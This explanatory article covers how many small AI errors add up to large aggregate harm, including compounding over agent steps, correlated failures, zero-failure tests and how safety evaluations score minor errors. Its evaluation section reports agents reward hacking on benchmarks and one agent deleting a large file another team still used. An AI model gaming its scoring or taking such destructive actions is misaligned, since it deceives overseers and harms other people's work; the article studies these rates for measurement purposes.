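# When many small AI errors add up to one large harm

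## Three ways small errors add up

Aggregate harm is the total harm a system's errors cause in a stated population over a stated period. For artificial intelligence (AI), this total can be large even when no single error matters much. One language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, may answer millions of questions a day, and every copy of the model has the same flaws. A wrong date in one answer is a nuisance, but it is a bigger problem if it appears in every answer to that question, or if an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) copies it into a contract early in a task and relies on it later.

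Most of the arithmetic is older than AI. Survey statisticians, doctors and quality engineers worked out much of it, and robotics researchers added a part on sequences of actions. The formulas are short, and most of the difficulty is in knowing when they apply.

### Error rate, exposure and severity

The error rate is the share of outputs, steps or tasks that contain an error. The choice of unit matters because an agent with a 1% error rate per step can have a 63% error rate per task if each task has 100 steps. Manufacturers often count defects per million opportunities instead. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to AI agents, counting each small action as one opportunity. The Six Sigma manufacturing standard allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

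Exposure is the number of occasions on which an error could occur, such as answers, miles or users in a stated period. Severity is how much harm one error does when it occurs. For one kind of error, expected harm is the product of the three quantities. Aggregate harm, in expectation, is the sum of those products over all kinds of error:

H = N₁p₁s₁ + N₂p₂s₂ + …

where N is exposure, p the error rate and s the severity.

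Suppose an office assistant gives ten million answers a month. One answer in a hundred contains a slip that wastes five minutes of the user's time, and one in ten million contains a severe error that wastes 10,000 hours of a firm's work. On average, about 8,300 hours a month are lost to slips and 10,000 to severe errors. If errors are independent, the slips take up nearly the same amount of time every month, but 37% of months have no severe error, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Someone who watched the assistant only during a month without a severe error would miss more than half of its expected harm.

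The sum needs a common unit, but lost minutes and broken bones do not obviously share one. It also assumes that an error is equally severe however many others occur with it, but a pharmacy that can correct one wrong prescription a day may be unable to correct a thousand on the same morning. Acting on the total also requires an aggregate threshold, which is a level of aggregate harm, measured or expected, at which an agreed action must follow.

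Small errors can lead to a large harm in three ways. Many minor harms can add up to a large one. A severe error that is very unlikely in any one use can become likely over many uses. A minor error can also cause a severe one later in the same task, as when an agent misreads a folder's name and then deletes the wrong folder. The first two risks grow with the number of uses, and the third grows with the length of the task. Correlation between errors affects all three, mainly by changing how the harm clusters.

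### Repetition

With N outputs and an error rate of p per output, the expected number of errors is Np. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because averages add up regardless. The chance of at least one error is a different quantity. Each output is free of error with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, all N are free of error with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one error is

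1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718…, so only the product Np matters. A one-in-a-million failure over a million uses has Np = 1 and a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The chance is about 10% after 100,000 uses and 95% after three million. A million uses produce one failure on average, but a failure isn't certain because some runs of a million contain two or three and others contain none.

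Np is also an upper limit on the chance of at least one error, whether or not the errors are independent. For example, an operator who wants less than a 1% chance of some disaster over a million uses can ensure this by keeping the error rate below one in a hundred million per use.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query, sampled repeatedly, produces a given behaviour on each try. An average error rate per output can hide large differences in this probability between queries. If one query in 10,000 has a 1% elicitation probability for some dangerous answer and all other queries have none, the average error rate is one in a million outputs. But a user who sends that one query a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once.

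### Chains of steps

Now let the N occasions be the steps of one task, and suppose that a single error ruins it. With an error rate of e per step (here a rate, not the constant above) and T steps, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^T.

The repetition formula applies here too, but now we want the chance of no error at all. Patel and colleagues calculate that an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 10 steps without error 90.4% of the time and 100 steps 36.6% of the time.

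| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If a task becomes ten times longer, the error rate per step must fall roughly tenfold to keep the same success rate. The table also shows why a small gain in accuracy can look like a large gain in ability. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it turns a 100-step task from a probable failure into a probable success.

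The formula holds if errors at different steps are independent, the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) is constant, and the agent never recovers from an error. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate and measures the length of a task by the time a human would need for it. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. In this model, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and the tasks it completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long.

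Each condition can fail, and the effect can be large. Errors may not be independent, for example, if they are concentrated in a few tasks. A model that gets every step wrong in 1% of its tasks and every step right in the rest has a 1% error rate per step, like the agent in the top row of the table, yet it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks. Recovery matters about as much. If an agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. Ord took the good fit of the constant-hazard curve as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

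The evidence from agents is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that a decline of this shape fits best for 28 of 36 model-task pairs. But Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" in *The Horizon Gap*. Ord has since concluded that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve of success against task length cannot show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, can produce the same curve.

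### When one mistake leads to more

The chain formula gives the chance that a task is completed without an error, but not how much goes wrong after an error happens. To work that out, we need to consider compounding in the strict sense, where an error at one step makes later steps worse or more likely to fail.

The standard result on how small errors add up comes from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. A driving system, for example, learns from recordings of a good driver, who stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road. If the system drifts a little, it encounters situations that were not in its training data, makes more mistakes, and drifts further. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads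 to a situation that no demonstration covered.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra loss from using a system that imitates an expert in place of the expert. If the system's error rate per step is ε in the situations that the expert meets, and each of T steps adds at most one unit of loss, then the extra loss is at most T²ε. Roughly, this is because the chance that the system leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. Once it has left, nothing is known about how it behaves, so it may lose one unit at every remaining step, which is at most T units. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

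With an error rate of 0.1% per step, separate errors over 100 steps would cause an average loss of 0.1 units, while the bound is 10. Over 1,000 steps, they would cause an average loss of one unit, while the bound is 1,000, or one unit for every step of the task. The loss can't go higher than that, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT², where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step.

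A bound of this kind describes the worst case. Most tasks produce fewer mistakes, but bad cases do exist. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence and takes its own last output as its next input. After one error, it keeps making mistakes until another error puts it back on track. With an error rate of 0.1% per step on correct inputs, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

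The same paper presents a training method, DAgger, that can keep the damage from growing with the square of the task's length. DAgger lets the system act, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adds those answers to the training data. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, the extra damage grows only in proportion to T. Suppose one wrong action eventually adds at most three units of damage and the error rate is 0.1% per step, now measured in the situations the system itself reaches. The bound for 1,000 steps is then three units. The ability to recover, which raised the success rate in the chain formula, therefore also determines whether the damage grows with the length of the task or with its square.

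Later work has weakened the pessimistic reading. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies systems that learn from recordings of an expert and cannot consult the expert during training. Instead of counting wrong actions, it trains them with the logarithmic loss, the usual training loss for language models, which penalises a system according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the system can in principle represent the expert's behaviour exactly, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to task length rather than its square. It does not grow at all if the most that can be lost over a whole task stays the same however long the task is. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and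 expert did not widen on longer tasks.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Foster and colleagues find that when the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth returns in the general case, though not where mistakes are recoverable. Often, too, a learner cannot match the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's hand differs from a human one. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which the learner must make some mistakes whatever it does, and argues that it then needs to interact with its environment and cannot learn from recordings alone. Quadratic growth is best seen as a real possibility for systems unprepared for their own mistakes, not as a general law of long tasks. Even where growth is not quadratic, the error rate per step that a tester measures on clean inputs can be well below the rate in use,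 where many inputs are the system's own earlier outputs.

### Correlated errors

Correlated errors occur together more often than independent errors would. The simplest source is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail from one shared cause. For example, if three companies' products all call the same model, a temporary fault in that model can cause errors in all three.

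Correlation leaves the expected number of errors alone and changes the spread around it. Let each of N decisions be wrong with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the N separate variances, p(1 − p) each, plus a term of r·p(1 − p) for every ordered pair of decisions. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so

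standard deviation = √( Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] ).

The number of pairs of errors grows with the square of N, while the number of separate variances grows only in proportion to N. So a correlation too weak to notice among ten decisions can, among a million, account for most of the variance in the total error.

A million decisions with a 0.1% error rate produce 1,000 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every batch of a million decisions has between 900 and 1,100 errors. If the correlation between errors in any two decisions is r = 0.01, the mean is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 3,160.

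A count that cannot fall below zero can still have a standard deviation three times its mean if the errors are concentrated in a few batches. For example, ten batches in eleven might contain no errors and the eleventh about 11,000. The correlation between any two decisions in the same batch is then almost exactly 0.01. A correlation of that size matters more when errors are rare. Here, once one decision is known to be wrong, the chance that any other given decision in the batch is wrong rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

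The example also shows that correlation can make harm less frequent. If the errors were independent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N would apply, and a batch of a million would almost certainly contain at least one error. Here, only one batch in eleven does. Whether this is better depends on severity. If 11,000 errors at once do eleven times the harm of 1,000, the average harm is the same. If they overwhelm whoever has to correct them, the clustered system is more harmful, and several clean batches are poor evidence that it is safe.

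A common way to express the loss of independence is the effective number, which is how many independent cases a correlated group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where its denominator is called the design effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of a trial with classes of 20 students and a correlation of 0.05 within a class. The design effect is 1.95, so the 20 students carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. For the million decisions above, the effective number is about 100. It never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes, so another million decisions would add almost nothing to it.

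The same formula applies to groups of models that check or vote on one another's answers. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five models, each with a 5% error rate per action, would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent. If the five always erred together, the vote would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as one model alone. Real groups fall between these extremes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten models judging other models' answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

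The effective number is easy to misuse because it describes only how precisely a group's average is known. Hossain and colleagues warn that their figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The effective number also does not measure how many people are affected. The million decisions still affect a million people, and an average of 1,000 of them get a wrong one.

### Systematic and random errors

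The errors discussed so far either happen or don't, but many errors also have a size and a direction. For example, an estimate can be too high or too low. When estimates are added together, random errors partly cancel, but systematic errors don't because they always go in the same direction.

If each of N results carries a systematic error b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, their total has a systematic error of Nb and a random error with standard deviation σ√N. The variances of independent errors add, so the total random error has variance Nσ², and its standard deviation is the square root of that.

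A program that sets prices might make random errors with a standard deviation of one euro and also set every price one cent too high. In a test of 100 prices, the random errors would add up to about €10 either way and the systematic error to €1, so the test would have little chance of revealing the systematic error. Over 10,000 prices, both would total about €100. Over a million, the systematic error would total €10,000, ten times the roughly €1,000 from random errors.

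The same is true of averages, so asking a model the same question many times has limited benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) splits the error of each numerical estimate into the model's overall bias, its bias on the particular question, and a residual that differs from answer to answer. Averaging N answers shrinks the residual in proportion to 1/√N but leaves both biases unchanged. In the paper's data, the biases were so much larger than the residual that thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

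Random errors do not always cancel. An overcharge and an undercharge can offset each other in the seller's accounts, but the customer who paid too much has still lost money. Wrong diagnoses do not cancel, because one cannot offset another. The total for harms like this grows in proportion to the number of cases, N, even if the errors are perfectly random. √N describes only how far that total typically strays from its mean.

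### What a test without failures can rule out

All these formulas require an error rate, but testing often turns up no errors when they are rare. The rate could still be above zero, but a clean test puts a rough upper limit on it. With n independent trials and an error rate of p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the rule of three, means that if n independent trials produce no failures, the error rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

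*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so a side effect nobody has seen can be listed as more common than it really is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes.

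The more familiar way of computing error bars fails here because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and a test without failures has no variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows such error bars shrinking to zero width on a 15-question mathematics test, which would wrongly imply that a model with a perfect score never errs. An exact calculation for 15 correct answers out of 15 allows an error rate of up to 18% per question.

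The rule of three also shows how large a test must be relative to later use. After n trials without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next N uses could still be as high as 3N/n. A test of 3,000 outputs is respectable by the standards of most evaluations, but even if it finds no errors, the expected number in the first million outputs could be as high as 1,000. To lower that bound to one, a developer would need three million trials without a failure. Tests that large are usually infeasible for severe errors in widely used systems, so developers also need other grounds for claiming that a system is safe.

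The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, but test questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends an adjustment that counts a group as a single observation if its scores always agree. Suppose a developer writes 100 test prompts, makes 100 small variations of each, and sees no failures in the resulting 10,000 trials. If the variations are effectively independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate per output. If every variation of a prompt always gives the same result, the test contains only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Over a million similar uses, the first bound allows up to 300 expected errors and the second allows up to 30,000.

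## How safety evaluations score minor errors

A safety evaluation tests how often a model does something harmful or forbidden, usually on a fixed set of prompts or tasks. The formulas above take the error rate and severity as given, but evaluators have to produce both. They decide what counts as an error, how to weigh minor errors against disastrous ones, and how to reduce thousands of results to a few numbers. These choices determine whether a trivial error affects the final score.

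### Pass or fail

The simplest method marks each output or task as a pass or a fail and reports the share of failures. A minor error then counts fully or not at all, depending on where the evaluators draw the line. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), for example, human annotators at Microsoft rated 1,250 model answers as safe or as low, medium or high in severity. They found some harm in 141 answers: 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. If any harm counts as a failure, the error rate per answer is 11.3%, and two thirds of the failures are minor. If only medium and high severity count, the rate is 3.7%, and the 95 low-severity answers are recorded as passes.

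Evaluators often score agents by whole runs, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system by cheating instead of doing the job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That run counts once, and it would still count once if the agent had deleted a dozen such files or only taken a trivial shortcut.

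The average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario scores 8.0%, and so does a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. If a firm's work resembled one of those two scenarios, the second model would cheat in every run.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a similar method. A monitoring model reads each run and decides whether the agent cheated at any point. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Such rates also rise with longer runs, since each additional action is another chance to cheat.

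Some people count trivial cheating because it might predict worse behaviour, whatever harm it does by itself. Cawley (2026) reports this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a good reason to record minor failures, but treating them as warning signs does not measure their combined harm. A model could cheat in small ways very often without ever doing anything worse, and the total harm could still be large.

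### Levels of severity

An ordinal scale, such as safe, low, medium and high, lets evaluators record minor errors without treating them as disasters. In a study by Hu and colleagues, annotators wrote prompts covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and rated the prompt and the answer independently on such a scale. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3.2%.

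The paper's counts imply that about four fifths of the 36% were harmless prompts with harmless answers. Only about 7% of all exchanges had a harmful prompt and an answer of the same severity.

The 3.2% consists of 40 answers, most of them minor errors that a pass-or-fail score handles badly. In 32 of the 40, the prompt was harmless and the model added unrequested harmful detail. Twenty-nine of those answers were low in severity, three were medium and none were high. A filter that checks only prompts would miss all 32. These percentages do not estimate harm in ordinary use, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover the scale rather than sampling them from real traffic.

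Severity levels rank answers by harm, but they don't specify how many low-severity answers do as much harm as one medium-severity answer. Anyone who wants to total the harm has to supply that number. Reporting a separate count for each level at least lets readers multiply each count by their own estimates of severity.

Minor harm is also hard to detect automatically. Hu and colleagues compared two language models with the human annotators. GPT-5 found 92% of the harmful labels that people had given to prompts but only 48% of those given to answers, and 77% of the harmful labels it gave to answers were false alarms. DeepSeek V3.1 found 32% of the harmful labels on answers. Adding examples from the same data barely helped. Most large evaluations now use a language model as the judge, so their error rates for minor harms can be much too high or much too low.

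### Weighted scores

A weighted score assigns a number to each level of severity and averages the results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues include one in a set of twelve metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a set of 165 general research and office tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline.

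Two of the twelve metrics concern safety. Compliance, written S_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity or refunding the right amount. Harm severity, written S_harm, looks only at the tasks with at least one violation. Each of these tasks receives the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. S_harm is 1 minus the average of those weights, so a higher number is better. The two combine into a safety score:

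safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

The product on the right is the chance of a violation in a task multiplied by the average severity of a violation. This is p × s from the aggregate harm formula, without the exposure N.

Suppose a careless agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks and no worse violations. Its compliance is 0.96, its harm severity metric is 0.75, and its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A dangerous agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks and no others. Its compliance is 0.99, its harm severity metric is 0, and its safety score is also 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Over a million tasks, the careless agent would commit 40,000 low-severity violations and the dangerous agent 10,000 high-severity ones.

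The scores are equal because the weights count one severe violation as much as four minor ones. For the office assistant in the previous section, one severe error wasted as much time as 120,000 slips. At those severities, the careless agent would waste about 3,300 hours over a million tasks, and the dangerous agent would waste 100 million. In another setting, the ratio might be four to one. Rabanser and colleagues describe their choice of metrics as subjective, and a user who knows how much harm each kind of error does in a particular business could replace the weights.

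The scoring also leaves out some minor errors at earlier stages. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low severity and ratings below 1.5 belong to no band, so the most trivial errors receive no weight. Above that level, only the worst violation in a task counts, so an agent that makes twenty small billing mistakes in one task does as well as an agent that makes one. Rabanser and colleagues chose this rule to prevent a task with many minor errors from outweighing a task with a single severe one. The rule is sensible for comparing agents on their worst conduct, but it omits part of the harm when the aim is to estimate the total.

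Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because safety violations are rare, extreme events that an average would obscure. The score averages three other qualities: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that committed a severe violation in one task out of a hundred would see its overall score fall by only 0.0025. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

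This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average, and both agents score above 0.99. Reading the two components separately, as the paper does in its results, fixes this. The most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. These errors are usually small and are easy to repeat across many customers.

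The test is too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe violations. Each model attempted each of the 26 airline tasks five times. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violation in 130 independent runs could still have a rate of up to 2.3% per task. If repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, only 26 trials would be independent, and the limit would be about 11%.

### Averages of the worst cases

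Another response to the problem of averages is to average only the worst results. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, sent the same 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic problems such as invented facts. If the four combined ratings are h₁ to h₄, the risk score for an answer is

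L = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, several mild faults in one answer add up to a higher risk score. An answer rated 0.1 on just one of the four dimensions has a risk score of about 0.11, while an answer rated 0.1 on all four has a score of about 0.42. A score based only on the highest rating would be the same for both answers.

The main statistic is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Here it is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of the 901. It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The paper's results only weakly support its argument that ordinary averages hide such differences. The two models with the closest averages, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.45, scored 3.50 and 3.78 on the worst 5%, a gap of 8%. Ranking the 11 models by average or by conditional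 value at risk gives the same order, except that those two models swap places.

A tail measure is the least suitable of these scores for minor errors, because it leaves out 95% of the results by design. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 became slightly worse on the other 856 prompts, adding 0.1 to L on each, its average would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, but its tail score would stay at 1.69 as long as none of those prompts entered the worst 5%. Abhishek and colleagues intend SHARP for excluding models whose worst behaviour is unacceptable, not for estimating harm rates in the real world.

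How the careless and dangerous agents compare depends heavily on the choice of score. The rows on the worst 5% and 1% measure harm by the weights 0.25 and 1.

| Score | Careless agent (4% low severity) | Dangerous agent (1% high severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any violation | 4% | 1% |
| Tasks with a high-severity violation | 0% | 1% |
| Safety score of Rabanser and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 |
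| Average weight in the worst 5% of tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average weight in the worst 1% of tasks | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expected violations in a million tasks | 40,000 low | 10,000 high |

The careless agent looks worse on the measure in the first row, better on those in the second and fifth, and equal on those in the third and fourth. Even the tail measure separates the agents only if its cutoff is narrow enough.

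### What happens outside the test

All these methods score a model's behavior on isolated prompts or tasks. Critics argue that some harms do not appear in such tests, however well evaluators grade each answer.

One objection to testing AI components separately is that each might pass its own test while the system as a whole causes harm. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The software looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second company's AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each output shapes the next step, so the errors compound across components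 instead of across the steps of one agent. Because different companies often control the components, perhaps nobody can see the whole chain. Neumann and Singh make a conceptual case and do not measure how often such cascades occur.

Harm can also build up over time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses cases in which every answer looks benign but the sequence is harmful. A student might talk to an AI companion daily for months and become dependent on it. A manager might receive many slightly biased answers and start to make biased hiring decisions. Grading single answers cannot capture this harm, because it is a change in the person. Measuring it requires following people's beliefs, decisions or wellbeing over repeated conversations. The paper argues for such studies but does not estimate how large these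 harms are.

Severity also depends on who receives the answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. Professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, using details such as debt, illness or isolation. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For low-vulnerability users, the ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

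The drop appeared for all three models and both subjects. In a second experiment, it shrank but did not disappear when the prompts included up to five facts about the user. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings. A judge model might lower its ratings simply because the profile describes someone vulnerable. Still, the finding fits common sense, because an error that is minor for one person, such as advice to put spare savings into shares, is serious for somebody about to miss a rent payment.

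The argument for isolated tests is that they are cheap and repeatable, and their results are comparable. An evaluator can send the same 901 prompts to 11 models and repeat the test when a new model appears. A study that follows people for months costs far more, and the model may be out of date by the end. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that controlled test sets are a necessary starting point and that static tests work well for content that is harmful in itself, such as toxic language. Kempermann and colleagues admit that they have no method for applying user profiles at scale, and Neumann and Singh want tests of whole systems to complement tests of models.

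This defence is convincing for comparing models, but much less so for estimating harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by first using studies with people to establish which patterns in a model's answers cause harm, then searching for those patterns with cheap static tests.

### Exposure, correlation and repeated harm

Even a perfect test of this kind would leave out three quantities that determine aggregate harm. One is exposure, the number of tasks an agent performs, which none of the scores above includes. A safety score of 0.99 is the same for an agent that performs a hundred tasks and for one that performs a hundred million. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that AI agents have no fixed distribution of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. They contrast this with aviation, where the target for catastrophic failures is one per billion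 flight hours. An airline can multiply that target by the hours it flies. To do the same for an AI system, a developer would need an error rate measured on tasks like those its users bring, and a count of those tasks.

The safety scores also do not measure correlation. The closest metric is one for consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues calculate for task success but not for safety violations. For each task they find the share of successful runs, q, then average (2q − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. The metric therefore separates concentrated failures from scattered ones, but it cannot show whether a fault would affect thousands of users on the same day or whether competing models would fail on the same tasks.

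Finally, the scores do not show whether the same person suffers repeatedly. If each of the careless agent's 40,000 minor violations is a one-euro overcharge, they could cost 40,000 customers one euro each, or 400 customers a hundred euros each. The safety score is 0.99 in both cases, because it averages over tasks without recording whom each one affected.

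## Engineering studies of failures that coincide or accumulate

The safety scores in the previous section don't measure how often a system runs or whether its failures coincide. Engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft and missiles have had to estimate both for decades. Because their systems are simpler than a language model, these engineers could count and explain failures that are hard to isolate in AI.

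### Why backup parts protect less than multiplication suggests

A safety system often has two or more channels, each able to do the whole job. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a million demands. But the pumps may come from the same factory, the same technician may service them, and one flood can stop both.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for these common-cause failures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets it out in a handbook for risk analysts. Let Q be the chance that a channel fails on demand. A fraction β of this chance comes from shared causes, which disable every channel at once, and the rest is independent:

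Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

Two channels both fail if each fails independently or if a shared cause strikes, so the chance of losing both is about

[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ.

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term, for independent failures, is less than one in a million, and the second, for shared causes, is one in 10,000. The pumps therefore fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if all their failures were independent, and shared causes account for more than 99% of the risk. A third pump would hardly help, because it would reduce the independent term to below one in a billion but leave the shared term at one in 10,000. Halving β would halve the risk. For rare failures like these, β is almost equal to the correlation r between the two channels.

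The beta-factor model's weakness is its assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel. US plant operators have mostly replaced it with models that let some channels survive. For example, suppose 10% of each channel's failures also affect at least one of two other channels, and half of those affect both of the others. All three channels then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, so the third pump does add some protection. Analysts estimate such fractions from records of past failures, and the NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where those records are limited.

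Using different kinds of equipment reduces the fraction of failures with a shared cause but may not eliminate it. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of the same water supply system. The two kinds of pump had similar parts. The NRC's handbook advises analysts to treat such cases as a source of uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, because there are too few to estimate a rate.

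### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a second copy doesn't protect against them. N-version programming is meant to solve this problem by having several teams write the program separately from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, engineers had built pairs of separately written programs into the wing flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into railway signals around Gothenburg. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

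Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

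The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07% per input. Given the programs' individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one input, but did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

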